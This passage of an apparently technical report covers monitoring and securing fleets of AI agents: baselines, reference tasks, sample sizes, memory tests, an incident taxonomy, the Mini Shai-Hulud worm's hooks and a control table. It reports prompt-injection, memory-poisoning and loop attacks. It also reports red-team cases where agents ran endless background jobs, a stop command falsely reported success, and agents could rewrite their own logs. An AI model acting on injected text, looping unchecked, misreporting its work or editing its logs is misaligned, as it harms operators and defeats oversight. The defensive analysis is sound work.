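Here *p*ᵢ is the recent share of action *i* and *q*ᵢ is its share in the reference period. *D* is zero when the two mixes are identical. Suppose 70% of an agent's actions in March were searches, 25% were drafts and 5% were requests for approval. In October the shares are 74%, 25% and 1%, so *D* is 0.025. The operator needs to know how much *D* varies in ordinary weeks to interpret that number, but the drop in approval requests is worth investigating at once. A change in the company's business could also shift the mix. Marín and Chaudhary have not yet measured how well their system works.

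### Recording a baseline

The operator can keep instruction files and skills under version control, which stores every past version and who changed it and why. A declared desired state also records everything else that should be running: the exact model and harness versions, each agent's tools and permissions, and the scheduled jobs with the name of the person who needs each one. Every night, ordinary software can compare the fleet with this declaration and list the differences. At the trading company, it might find that an agent has rewritten a line of AGENTS.md, or that the permission to export customer files is still in place after the audit has ended.

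Such a comparison can't show whether a change did harm, and it misses changes the provider makes to a model without renaming it. Memory needs different treatment because it is supposed to change daily. The operator can save a dated copy each night and use the copies to find when a bad note first appeared.

### Running reference tasks

Reference tasks test behaviour directly. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small, fixed set of tasks drawn from core work and past failures. The operator runs them whenever the model, the prompts or the document collection changes, and uses the results to decide whether to accept the change or roll it back. Because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, the operator checks for broken requirements, such as a new factual error, rather than exact wording.

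The tasks must also run on a schedule, because the operator may not know that anything has changed. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider silently updates the model.

The trading company could build reference tasks from an invoice from an unknown supplier, an order with no delivery date and a damaged stock record. It should run them on copies of the mailbox and payment system so that a test can't pay anyone, but the conditions should otherwise match live work. Anthropic says two unrelated experiments at first made its idle-session bug hard to reproduce, and InfoQ adds that staff were using different builds from customers. Some reference tasks should therefore start in a long conversation that has sat idle or been compacted.

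The operator can check a repair to the harness by replaying an old failure instead of running the agent again. *Chronicle* (2026) describes software that runs new code at selected points and takes every other model or tool response from a recording. On six recorded failures, a full replay made no model calls and produced the same run in all 20 repetitions. Replay is cheap, but the operator can't use it to detect a change in the model, because the recorded answers come from the old one.

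### How many runs a comparison takes

A single failed task is weak evidence because agents sometimes fail by chance. For two independent sets of runs, a standard formula given by Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, reduces to

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *n* is the number of runs for each version, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new success rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂ four times in five.

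| Success rate falls from | To | Runs per version, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | 8,150 |
| 95% | 90% | 430 |
| 90% | 80% | 200 |
| 95% | 83% | 100 |
| 95% | 70% | 30 |

Gradual degradation is easier to detect against an old baseline than a recent one. If a success rate of 95% falls by one point a month, it reaches 83% after a year. Comparing each month with the one before would take about 8,150 runs per version to detect the first drop reliably, and about 21,600 to detect the twelfth. Comparing the final rate with the original baseline would take only about 100 runs per version. An operator who updates the baseline every month can therefore miss the whole decline.

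A small operator can't afford to detect small declines quickly. If each reference task takes ten steps and costs 35 cents with caching, 430 runs cost about $150. Running them every day would cost about $4,500 a month, three quarters of the trading company's $6,000 budget. For larger tasks that cost $5 to $15 per run, Bhardwaj estimates that one check of 50 scenarios, with 100 runs of each, would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

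The company could instead run 15 reference tasks a day for about $5 a day and collect 430 results in a month. If its agents handle 200 real tasks a day, a five-point decline would cause about 290 extra failures in that time. A collapse would show up within two days, after thirty runs at a total of about $10. A small operator can therefore expect reference tasks to catch serious breakage much sooner than a gradual decline.

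The operator has to do the baseline runs only once. With a very large stored baseline, detecting a fall from 95% to 90% takes about 185 new runs instead of 430. A weekly test at the 5% level will raise two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes, so the right response to a borderline result is to run another batch. Bhardwaj's software reports such results as "inconclusive" instead of forcing a pass or a fail.

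### Getting more information from each run

Pairing means running both versions on the same tasks and comparing them task by task. It removes the variation that comes from some tasks being harder than others. If *ρ* is the correlation between the two versions' results on the same task, the term in square brackets shrinks by

2*ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

If two versions' scores on the same tasks have a correlation of 0.5, a paired comparison can detect a fall from 95% to 90% with about 226 tasks per version, instead of the 430 needed for an unpaired one. Across 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing reduced the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this reduction "free" because both versions usually face the same questions anyway.

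With several common sample-size calculators, operators can underestimate the number of tasks they need if they multiply the result by 1 − *ρ*. In Kotawala's example, this tempting shortcut gives 515 tasks when the correct number is 1,028.

Pairing also helps only if both versions tend to fail on the same tasks. If every task has the same 5% chance of failing at random, the correlation is zero and pairing saves nothing. An operator who reaches 430 by running 20 tasks about 22 times each can't draw conclusions about all the agents' work. Those runs are good evidence about the 20 tasks, but the decline may affect others.

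Graded scores carry more information than pass-or-fail results. Suppose the company uses a checklist to score each task from 0 to 1, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.15. Detecting a drop of 0.05 in the average then takes about 140 runs per version, or about 70 if both versions run the same tasks and their scores have a correlation of 0.5.

Bhardwaj goes further and turns each run into a "behavioural fingerprint", a set of numbers describing features such as which tools the agent used. In his tests, fingerprints detected 86% of regressions, while pass-or-fail testing detected none. Stopping each test as soon as the evidence was sufficient cut the number of runs by 78%. These are one developer's results for his own software. His 7,605 trials cost $227, or about 3 cents each, so the results are weak evidence about tasks that cost several dollars. A changed fingerprint can also mean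 that the agent has found a better method, so someone still has to judge the work.

Results for groups of similar tasks can reveal a decline that the overall average hides. *CASPER* (2026), a study of regression testing, groups tasks because single tasks are too noisy and the overall average is too coarse. Suppose payments make up a tenth of the company's reference tasks, and their success rate falls from 95% to 45% while the rates for other tasks stay the same. The overall rate falls by only five points, which takes hundreds of runs to detect, but 20 payment runs per version would very probably reveal the problem. The operator should choose the groups beforehand, because testing ten groups a week at the 5% level produces about 26 false alarms a year.

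### Checking what a skill depends on

Some skills become outdated because something outside the fleet changes, and an operator can check for that without running the agent. Suppose a skill places orders through version 2 of a supplier's ordering service and mentions version 1 in a comment. The skill breaks if the supplier withdraws version 2, but not if it withdraws version 1. A monitor that treats both changes alike will raise false alarms.

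In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) present SkillGuard, a tool built to separate the two cases. It first collects everything in a skill that refers to the outside world, such as web addresses, version numbers and settings. A language model then labels each reference as something the skill relies on or a passing mention. SkillGuard checks only the references the skill relies on, using either a list of known changes or live sources such as software registries. When a check fails, it gives the model the outdated assumption and the line that contains it, and prompts it for a repair.

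SkillGuard raised no false alarms in 599 cases where a skill was still valid. Simpler probes, which checked every address and version number they found, had a false-positive rate of 40%. Of the 599 cases, 349 were easy because the skill was identical or only its formatting differed. In the other 250, actual values changed without affecting the skill. The true false-positive rate for such cases could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%.

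SkillGuard misses many real changes. It found 76% of known changes with the best of five models and 24% with the worst. In a live test on 49 real skills, 22 of which were initially judged outdated, it flagged 14. Twelve of those flags were correct, and the researchers later decided that the other two skills were outdated too. But 10 of the 35 skills it did not flag were outdated, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a skill still works. Where the operator has a safe copy of the skill's environment, running the skill there is more reliable.

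One round of repair succeeded in 78% of cases when the model had SkillGuard's details, compared with 10% when the researchers told it only that the skill was outdated. Most of that gain seems to come from telling the model what had changed, since a plain description of the change achieved 60%, which was not significantly different from 78% statistically. The success test checked only that the new value had replaced the old one, not that the skill worked. SkillGuard repaired none of the three skills affected by a change in login method.

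It would probably miss the trading company's reordering problem, since no public registry would list the fact that the company's own warehouse system now counts boxes instead of single items. The company can write down its assumption that the system counts single items and test it every morning by looking up a product whose stock it knows.

### Testing what a memory does

Reading a memory may not reveal whether it causes harm, because its effect depends on the decision. The direct test is to have the agent make the same decision with and without the memory. The trading company's agent chose a cheap backup plan after saving the note "prefers the cheapest option". The company can restore the situation just before that choice and rerun the decision five times with the note and five times without it. If the agent reliably chooses longer storage without the note, the note is too broad and should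 mention only flights.

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into an automatic defence. It returns an agent to the moment before an action, rewrites one memory to remove the suspected harmful part, and runs the agent to the end with both the original and the rewritten memory. For each pair, it records whether the next action changed, whether an attack stopped working, whether a policy violation disappeared and whether a failed task succeeded. It runs each comparison three times and takes the majority result. With four memories per step, one decision needs 12 altered replays, which is too slow during live work.

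Pan and colleagues therefore trained a small model on these results to predict a memory's effect before the agent acts. If the predicted risk is too high, a larger model rewrites the memory. In tests with planted memories, the system added about 1.5 seconds and 1,000 tokens per task. Against memories that stayed dormant until a particular topic came up, it lowered the attack success rate from 77.4% to 3.3% on one benchmark and raised task success from 11.5% to 56.1%.

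False alarms are a bigger problem for DriftGuard than these results suggest. When allowed to flag 10% of harmless memories, it found between 48% and 73% of the harmful ones, depending on the benchmark and the agent's model. On the hardest benchmark, only about 3% to 4% of memories were harmful, so at least four out of five flagged memories would have been harmless. Rewriting a harmless memory may remove something useful, and task success collapsed at a threshold so low that DriftGuard rewrote nearly everything.

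DriftGuard also tests one memory at a time. If the company's agent has two notes about saving money, removing either one may change nothing because the other has the same effect. All the attacks in the study came from planted memories, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well the test works on notes that became misleading through ordinary use. For those, an operator can run the with-and-without test offline on the few memories that influence payments or customer data.

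### Expiry dates

An expiry date removes old material even if nobody notices it is old. If the trading company grants three temporary permissions a month and each lasts 90 days, about nine are active at any time, plus any that someone has renewed. Scheduled jobs can expire too, so the weekly price email to a departed purchasing manager would end when nobody renewed it.

For memories, Lam and colleagues suggest a freshness score that falls with time:

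*w* = exp(−(*t*/*η*)^*κ*)

Here *t* is the time since the agent last successfully retrieved the memory, *η* sets how quickly the score falls, and *κ* sets the shape of the curve. The harness archives or deletes the memory when *w* falls below a threshold. With *η* = 90 days, *κ* = 1 and a threshold of 0.2, an unused memory lasts about 145 days.

An expiry clock that resets whenever the agent uses a note is a poor guide to whether the note is correct. A wrong supplier address never expires if the agent looks it up every week, while a correct note about the annual audit is deleted before the next audit. For important facts, the clock should run from the last time a person or a reliable source confirmed them.

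Restrictions should not expire automatically. If a permission lapses by mistake, the agent fails visibly and someone renews it, but without a restriction such as "ask before you pay anyone new", the agent starts paying new people without asking. Temporary restrictions can have a review date instead and stay in force until somebody removes them.

### Trying a change on a few agents, and rebuilding the rest

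After its three faulty changes, Anthropic announced gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it spreads. It also promised broader tests of every change to the system prompt, including tests that remove one line at a time to measure each line's effect. Such a test had shown that the instruction to write less hurt performance. These measures are sensible, but Anthropic has not yet published evidence of how much they help.

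The trading company could give a new instruction file to two of its ten supplier agents and compare them with the other eight in the same week. If the provider changes the model during the trial, the change affects both groups, so the comparison remains fair. The company should assign incoming questions at random, or the two agents may receive easier ones. It should also keep the two agents from writing to the shared supplier folder, which could carry the effects of the new file to the other eight.

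If each agent answers ten questions a day, a fall from 95% to 70% would probably be clear within two days, but a fall to 90% would take about 16 days to show. A staged rollout therefore protects well against a badly broken update and limits the damage to two agents in the meantime, but it can't prove in a few days that a change is harmless.

Periodic rebuilding removes changes that nobody recorded. For example, once a quarter the company creates a fresh agent from the approved files, permissions and reviewed memories, then runs the reference tasks on both it and the old agent. Both use the current model, so any difference comes from the configuration. This would expose the loss if a fleet had a success rate of 83% and a clean configuration would achieve 88%. Detecting that difference takes about 775 unpaired runs per version, so a small operator may prefer to rebuild on a schedule without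 waiting for proof.

A rebuild restores only the configuration. It can't recall an email or recover a payment, and it brings back any skill that was already outdated when the company approved it. If the rebuilt agent fails at a task the old one could do, the baseline was missing something the agent needed, and the company should find out what it was before retiring the old agent.

### Whether a baseline prevents learning

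A fleet that always returns to last year's configuration would lose every update made since then, including new supplier addresses, better ways of working and fixes for security flaws. Lam and colleagues describe this problem as the stability-plasticity dilemma, in which a memory that resists bad changes also resists good ones.

The objection is decisive against freezing a fleet, but a baseline can be updated. An agent can propose a change, which can become part of the approved configuration once it passes review. The company should also keep the original baseline so it can detect a large decline that builds up through many small approved changes.

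Reviewing every memory would take too long. If each of the 20 agents saves five memories a day, reading all 100 at 30 seconds each takes 50 minutes. The company can let agents save ordinary facts immediately, with a source and an expiry date, and review only memories that affect payments, permissions or standing instructions. If those make up 5%, the review takes two and a half minutes a day. Lam and colleagues propose a similar, untested checkpoint, in which software compares a new memory with established facts before storing it permanently.

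Security fixes need to go out faster than other updates. The company can install an urgent fix on one agent, run a short set of reference tasks for an hour, and then update the rest unless something obvious breaks. A test of thirty runs is too small to rule out a slight decline, but a known security flaw is usually the greater risk, and the company can continue the longer comparison afterward.

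## Incidents that belong to more than one class

Suppose a stranger's email makes one of the trading company's agents repeat a search all night, at a cost of $200. This is an external injection if classified by cause, because an outsider's text started it. It is a loop if classified by mechanism, the way the harm unfolded, and a cost runaway if classified by damage, because the company lost only money. The choice affects what the company fixes. The next hostile email may still work if the company only lowers the spending limit, and a broken tool may start another $200 loop if it only blocks the sender.

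### When an outsider causes the spending

The clearest example comes from a study by Shapira and colleagues, in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents fail. One researcher, who did not own the agents, tried four ways to trap them in a loop.

In the first attempt, the researcher asked an agent called Ash to watch its files until nothing changed, and Ash stopped after about three minutes. The researcher then asked Ash to write the time of each check into the file it was watching, so that every check changed the file. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed wasted resources among the problems but left both programs running. A third attempt, a conversation between Ash and another agent called Flux, ended by itself after six minutes.

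In the fourth attempt, the researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages and always add a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. They also designed a protocol for working together and saved it as a skill, and Flux scheduled a job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

At Claude Opus 5.5's input price, 60,000 tokens cost 24 cents. The 60,000 probably counts only the messages, since a harness that resends its context can use that many tokens in a few calls. If the agents exchanged 200 messages of 300 tokens each, and every call resent the conversation along with 20,000 tokens of instructions, they would have used about 10 million input tokens, or $40 without caching. Both amounts are small, but the process had no end point, and the same request to a busier pair of agents could have cost far more.

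The relay fits two definitions, because an outsider's instruction started it and the agents' own operation kept the spending going. The study also includes a loop that no outsider caused, in which an owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and the agent kept answering messages it had already answered. The researchers eventually solved this by restricting replies to unread mail. The two loops look much alike in a log but need different fixes. A rule about who may give the agent orders would have prevented the relay but not the repeated replies, which came from the owner's own instruction and could have been prevented by wording it more carefully.

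Shapira and colleagues acknowledge in a later version of their paper that their setup did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which advise against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat channels. An operator who follows that advice closes the route the researcher used, but hostile text can still arrive by email or from a web page.

*LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such text can prolong a task. The attacker tries to make the agent misjudge whether it has finished, rather than to steal data or change the answer. Across eight models, the attacks made agents take 3.57 times as many steps on average and 25 times as many in the worst case. Token use rose 3.93 times. Agents were harder to delay on tasks with a result they could check, such as mathematics, than on open-ended research. This suggests that the trading company's price comparisons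 are more exposed than its invoice checks. The tools were simulated, which isolated the effect on the model but left out the errors and limits of real services.

Without caching, a ten-step task costs the agent in the earlier cost table $1.26. If an attack stretches the task to 36 steps, it costs about $8.28, and at 25 times the normal length it would cost about $272. The trading company's limit of $5 per run would end both attacks after 26 steps.

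But a limit also gives the attacker a way to stop the fleet. The company allows $25 per agent and $300 for all 20 agents each day, so an attacker who drives twelve agents to their limits also stops the other eight. The company then loses a day's work as well as $300. Some attacks of this kind hardly show up as spending. In another of Shapira and colleagues' cases, a non-owner overloaded an agent's email server with about ten messages, each with an attachment of roughly 10 MB.

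### When an injection becomes configuration

An injected instruction normally loses its influence when the session ends, but it can last much longer if the agent saves it to memory or a file. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an older attack on websites, in which someone saves hostile code in a site's database and the browsers of later visitors run it.

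The researchers tested 486 cases on an agent similar to OpenClaw, using five models and tasks from online shopping, travel and finance. Each case had two sessions. In the first, the agent received the attacker's request and could save something. The researchers then discarded the conversation and kept only what the agent had saved. In the second session, a user made an ordinary request, and the attack counted as successful only if the saved material changed the outcome in the attacker's favour.

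On average, 41.9% of attempts succeeded. The agents saved the hostile material in 77.4% of attempts, and 86.3% of what they saved reached the model in the second session. Attempts to plant a false fact succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for attempts to change the agent's actions and 6.8% for attempts to change its preferences. The figure for actions is the most relevant to external injection, because a false fact is not an instruction.

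Whether the material reached the next session also depended on where the agent saved it. Everything in files that the harness always loads reached the next session, compared with about half of what the agent had to search for. In OpenClaw, the harness always loads AGENTS.md, but the agent has to search for old daily logs, so an operator looking for planted instructions should start with the files that load automatically.

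Four open-source detectors flagged between 0% and 14.8% of the attacks in the first session, and between 0.4% and 36.2% in the second. These detectors are small, fairly old classifiers, and the study did not include the strongest current models, so a well-defended fleet might do considerably better. Still, the result shows that an operator can't assume a filter built for single conversations will also protect memory.

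A fleet that saves memories automatically also has many chances to save a bad one. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) estimates this risk with the same formula as for repeated injection attempts. If the trading company's agents read four hostile items a day and each has a 0.1% chance of leaving a harmful entry that an agent can later retrieve, the chance of at least one such entry reaches about 30% after 90 days, assuming nobody finds or deletes it. A single entry can do harm repeatedly, because an agent with 48 heartbeats a day may load it 4,320 times in 90 days.

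Clearing the conversation does not help, because the harness also builds the context from instruction files and memory. It loads these again at the start of the next session, including whatever the attacker got the agent to save. Searching for the attacker's original words may not help either, since the agent may have summarized them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that deleting the email that triggered an attack leaves the planted memory in place, and that restoring a backup may bring the memory back.

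Other agents can also pass the instruction back to a cleaned agent. In Matsuoka's invented example with two kinds of agent, the rate of spread within each kind is below the threshold of 1, but messages between the kinds raise the combined rate to 1.092. Isolating the agents from outside content and restricting what they can store lowers the combined rate to 0.381. At the trading company, a cleaned agent could pick up the same instruction again from the shared supplier folder.

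A planted memory counts as external injection because of its cause, but it needs the same repair as configuration degradation. The operator has to find the last good copy of the configuration and restore it. A planted memory does not meet the definition of configuration degradation, which requires many small changes.

### The start-up hooks of Mini Shai-Hulud

An attack on software packages in May 2026 changed agents' settings in this way on a large scale. Kurmi (2026) reported on May 11 for the security company StepSecurity, in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, that a group called TeamPCP had infected packages from TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript tools. The malware was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It stole the credentials that automated build systems use to publish software, then used them to publish infected versions of more packages.

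According to VentureBeat, the worm published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes, and the campaign reached 172 packages within 48 hours. The security company Aikido counted 169 package names on npm, the main repository for JavaScript. The Hacker News (2026) put the packages' combined downloads at more than 518 million, but that total is not a count of infections. At least 400 code repositories contained stolen credentials, which is firmer evidence of harm.

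Checking where the packages came from would not have exposed the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports that the malicious versions carried valid certificates of origin because the attacker had used TanStack's real release process.

The worm also added a start-up hook, a command that a program runs automatically at a set moment, to the settings of Claude Code, and a similar task to those of the code editor VS Code. Opening the project was then enough to run the malware again. VentureBeat notes that these settings are in the project's folder, so uninstalling the infected package does not remove them. According to Phoenix Security's *Mini Shai-Hulud*, the malware keeps returning until someone cleans the hook files.

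The hooks could also spread to people who had never installed an infected package. OpenSourceMalware describes a variant that wrote the hooks into up to fifty branches of every repository the victim's account could reach. A colleague who opened one of those branches would have received the hook with the rest of the code. Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026) likewise reports that the worm no longer needed package installations to spread.

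A hook is worse than a planted memory in one respect: like a malicious plugin, it runs without consulting the model.

The attack is difficult to classify. If an agent installs an infected package during a task, the attack is external injection in the form of code. If a developer installs it, the agent ends up with the same altered settings, but the definition of external injection does not strictly apply because no agent has taken in anything from outside. The change is also too sudden to count as degradation. The operator should treat both versions as external injection for prevention, because both begin with unreviewed outside code, and as configuration problems for repair.

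These reports concern developers' computers and automated build systems, not always-on fleets. An always-on coding agent would probably restart the malware whenever it opened an infected project, though this is an inference.

### When degradation makes the other threats worse

Degrading configuration can remove a protection without causing any harm until a hostile message arrives or a tool breaks. Researchers have measured parts of this sequence, but the link to a real attack is mostly inferred.

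The best evidence concerns lost rules. In the earlier inbox experiment, agents deleted mail without permission far more often when compaction had dropped the rule against acting. That experiment had no attacker, but suppose the trading company has told an agent in chat to ask before paying anyone new, and compaction drops the rule in May. In June, a fraudster sends an invoice with an instruction to pay at once. The agent, which might have asked for approval in April, pays. The lost rule and the injected instruction both caused the payment, and preventing either could have stopped it.

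A spending cap can go out of date without anyone editing it. Khan's tests showed that a new model can make an old step limit nearly useless. A dollar cap can also become too high. If the company raises its limit from $5 to $50 per run for a stocktake in January and never lowers it, a looping agent can take 101 steps instead of 26. Neither example comes from a reported incident.

The third possibility is a switch to a cheaper model that resists hostile text less well. The replayed attacks on Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol showed that models differ in resistance, but size and price are poor guides to it. In Xu and colleagues' LoopTrap study, the simpler attacks made GPT-4o-mini take 3.50 times as many steps as normal and the larger GPT-4o take 3.08 times as many. The gap is modest, and the paper's discussion and detailed results are inconsistent about which model was more vulnerable.

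Xie and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often on the smallest model they tested, Llama 3.1 8B, than on the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which an operator might not expect. Averaged over the three kinds of task, the success rates were about 17% and 64%. The small model readily saved hostile material but often failed to act on it later, which may be partly because it is less capable. An operator therefore has to test the particular replacement on the fleet's own tasks. No public report seems to trace a successful attack to a model switch made to save money.

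A single deliberate switch to a new model becomes part of configuration degradation when the company also leaves old step limits in place and adds permissions to make up for the new model's mistakes, resulting in a combination nobody has tested. The switch by itself does not count as degradation.

### Prevent by cause, contain by damage

Classifying incidents by cause is most useful for prevention, because the cause shows what the operator has to change. After the relay between Ash and Flux, the operator needs to limit who can instruct an agent, whereas the repeated email replies call for a better instruction. If an incident has two causes, the operator should record both. A company that classifies incidents only by damage would file every LoopTrap-style attack under overspending and conclude that its agents are rarely injected.

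The operator usually sees the damage first and may not learn the cause for days. If the agent is overspending, the operator can block its spending before knowing whether a stranger or a faulty tool caused it. If data is leaving, the operator can disconnect the agent and revoke its credentials. If the agent is only working badly, the operator can suspend it and restore the last approved configuration.

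The order of these steps can still depend on the mechanism. VentureBeat cites an analysis by the security company Wiz, which found that cancelling the stolen credentials before isolating an infected machine could cause Mini Shai-Hulud to wipe the user's home directory. When unknown code may be running, the operator should therefore disconnect the machine before cancelling credentials.

The operator should also copy the logs, context and stored files before cleaning anything, because cleanup can destroy evidence. The log of tool calls may not be enough to identify the cause. Matsuoka warns that a planted memory, a malicious skill and a model with a hidden backdoor can all produce the same sequence of calls, yet each needs different evidence and a different repair. The checks below therefore compare what the agent did with what it had read and with what had changed.

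| Symptom | Classes that could produce it | Check that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Spending rises but completed work does not | Any of the three | Find the first unnecessary step and read what entered the context just before it. A tool error suggests a runaway, and a request from outside suggests an injection. If neither is there, compare the model, prompts and caching with last month's. |
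| Two agents exchange messages for days | Cost runaway or external injection | Find the first message and establish who sent it and whether that person had authority over the agents. |
| The fleet reaches its daily limit early | Any of the three, or simply more work | Compare the cost per completed order with an ordinary day, then check whether the limit still suits the current model and workload. |
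| An agent pays or writes to someone without a request from the operator | External injection, degradation or both | Look for the request in everything the agent read. Separately, check whether the rule requiring approval was still in its context. |
| An odd action returns in a fresh session | External injection that the agent stored, or degradation | In a test environment, start with a clean configuration and restore memory, skills and settings one at a time. When the action returns, trace who or what wrote that item. |
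| An unknown program starts when an agent opens a project | External injection, or a hook that an employee forgot | Disconnect the machine, then compare the start-up settings with the approved copy. For Mini Shai-Hulud, Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* names the VS Code task file and the Claude Code settings file. |
| Results get slowly worse | Degradation, or false facts that an outsider planted in memory | Run the same reference tasks with the old and current configurations on the same model. If only the current one does badly, look for the responsible entry and its source. If both do badly, suspect the model or an outside service. |

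## Which mitigation addresses which class

Most controls work well against one class of threat and do little about the other two. The table rates thirteen controls. "Limits" means the harm can still happen but is smaller, and "detects" means the operator can find out about it, often afterwards. The ratings are judgments, because no published study seems to have tested all these controls against all three classes. Podala Narasimha similarly rates controls against ten threats on Kubernetes, also without measurements.

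| Control | Cost runaway | External injection | Configuration degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard spending cap | Limits: the agent stops at the cap | Limits wasted money but not data loss | Does nothing: bad work can cost the same as good work |
| Loop detector or circuit breaker | Limits: ends many loops early | Does nothing about a theft that takes two successful calls | Detects tools that start failing, but not wrong results |
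| Narrow permissions | Limits: the agent can't rent servers or start sub-agents | Limits: forbidden actions fail whatever the model has read | Does nothing: an agent can do poor work with permitted tools |
| Separating the plan from the data | Does nothing: a plan can contain a useless loop | Prevents outside text from adding steps, but not false data | Does nothing: the planner still follows outdated rules |
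| Filter on incoming text | Makes it slightly worse: every check costs money | Prevents some attacks | Does nothing: outdated rules don't look hostile |
| Human approval | Limits purchases but not token costs | Prevents the listed actions if the reviewer reads carefully | Limits: a reviewer can reject a bad edit |
| Pinned versions | Prevents cost jumps from unplanned updates | Prevents a poisoned update but makes old flaws last longer | Prevents surprise updates, but not the company's own edits |
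| Baselines and reference tasks | Makes it slightly worse: tests cost money and finish too late to stop a loop | Detects planted files and memories, usually after the harm | Detects decline, and large drops soonest |
| Expiry dates | Prevents forgotten jobs from running for years | Limits: an attacker finds fewer old permissions to misuse | Limits stale material, but makes it worse if a restriction expires |
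| Separate identity for each agent | Detects which agent is spending | Limits: a stolen key opens only one agent's systems | Detects who changed a shared file |
| Logs the agent can't edit | Detects the first useless step | Detects what the agent read and did | Detects when its behaviour changed |
| Stop mechanism outside the agent | Limits further spending | Limits further harm but can't recall data | Limits bad work until someone repairs the agent |
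| Tested recovery | Limits downtime but doesn't return the money | Limits: removes planted instructions | Limits: restores the approved configuration |

### Why most controls cover only one class

A spending cap can miss data theft because stealing data may cost very little. When a hostile email made one of the trading company's agents send out the price list, the turn would have cost about 40 cents at Claude Opus 5.5's prices, far below the company's limit of $5 per run. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, uses a budget to limit how much permitted work an agent may do, but having money left never gives the agent permission to do something.

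Narrow permissions would have prevented the price list leak, but they don't help with the agent that orders unneeded goods because its skill mistakes boxes for single items. That agent needs permission to place orders to do its job, so removing that permission would also stop the necessary orders.

Baselines can catch the reordering problem, but only after enough evidence has accumulated. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes a drift indicator that covers 30 days of an agent's decisions. A loop costing $1,350 a day would add up to $40,500 in that time, and an injected instruction can cause damage in seconds.

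### Four controls that help against all three

Four controls are useful whatever caused the harm: a separate identity for each agent, logs the agent can't edit, a stop mechanism outside the agent and tested recovery. They rarely prevent the first bad action, but they help the operator find the responsible agent, stop it and repair it. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), a scheme for listing an agent's risky features, recommends a similar set for highly autonomous agents with powerful tools: minimal permissions, human approval, an emergency stop and tamper-resistant logs.

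With separate identities, the trading company can cancel one agent's access without stopping the other 19. Sub-agents need their own identities too. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could. Narrowing only the parent's job description therefore does not limit what its sub-agents can do.

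Many agents keep their own logs. With permission checks switched off, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own session transcripts. Li and colleagues also added a forged record to saved sessions. When the sessions resumed, all three programs tested loaded the record as a message from the user, in all eight runs per program. A log that agents can edit is therefore unreliable evidence and another way to inject instructions. A gateway should write the log to storage that the agents have no permission to change.

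The log also has to contain enough to reconstruct an incident. *AgentRiskBOM* scores how well different kinds of agent meet this requirement. Coding agents scored highest, averaging 34.6 out of 100, and agents that answer questions from retrieved documents scored lowest, at 21.0.

A stop command inside the agent's own software may not work. Claude Code's stop command reported success in all five runs while the process it was supposed to stop kept running. In Podala Narasimha's architecture, the operator instead revokes the agent's identity, so the gateway refuses everything the agent tries, even if the agent's program is still running. The rehearsed procedure also shuts down the program, cuts its network access and ends its open sessions. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) recommends quarterly drills that record how long a stop takes.

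The trading company should also test recovery by restoring one agent from its backup and checking that the agent works, that cancelled keys stay cancelled and that deleted jobs do not return. Li and colleagues' list of missing protections starts with rollback and logs outside the agent's control. They also point out that nobody has a good definition of rollback for actions that have already affected the outside world, such as sending an email.

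### Why limits on single agents do not add up

If each of the trading company's 20 agents may place orders of up to $500, the fleet can commit $10,000 at once without any agent breaking its limit. This becomes likely when all the agents have the same reason to buy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a distinctive risk of multi-agent systems, because every check on a single agent can pass while the fleet fails.

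Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated the problem using 50 purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, subject to a rate limit. The company could tolerate $250,000 in unrecoverable losses a day. On average, it could recover 75% of a purchase's value by cancelling or reselling, so 25% counted as a loss. For 5% of the day, a price alert made every agent 100 times as likely to propose a purchase.

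With only the individual limits, the fleet exceeded the company's $250,000 tolerance in all 300 runs. Its exposure averaged 2.4 times that amount, or about $600,000. Mohammadi then kept the tolerance fixed and changed the number of agents. Ten agents stayed within the tolerance, 200 reached 9.7 times it, and 1,000 reached 48 times it, or $12 million.

The 48 follows almost directly from the setup, because a fleet of 1,000 is 20 times as large as one of 50, and 20 times 2.4 is 48. So the simulation is good evidence that individual limits have to shrink as a fleet grows, but it can't show how often real agents would all buy at once.

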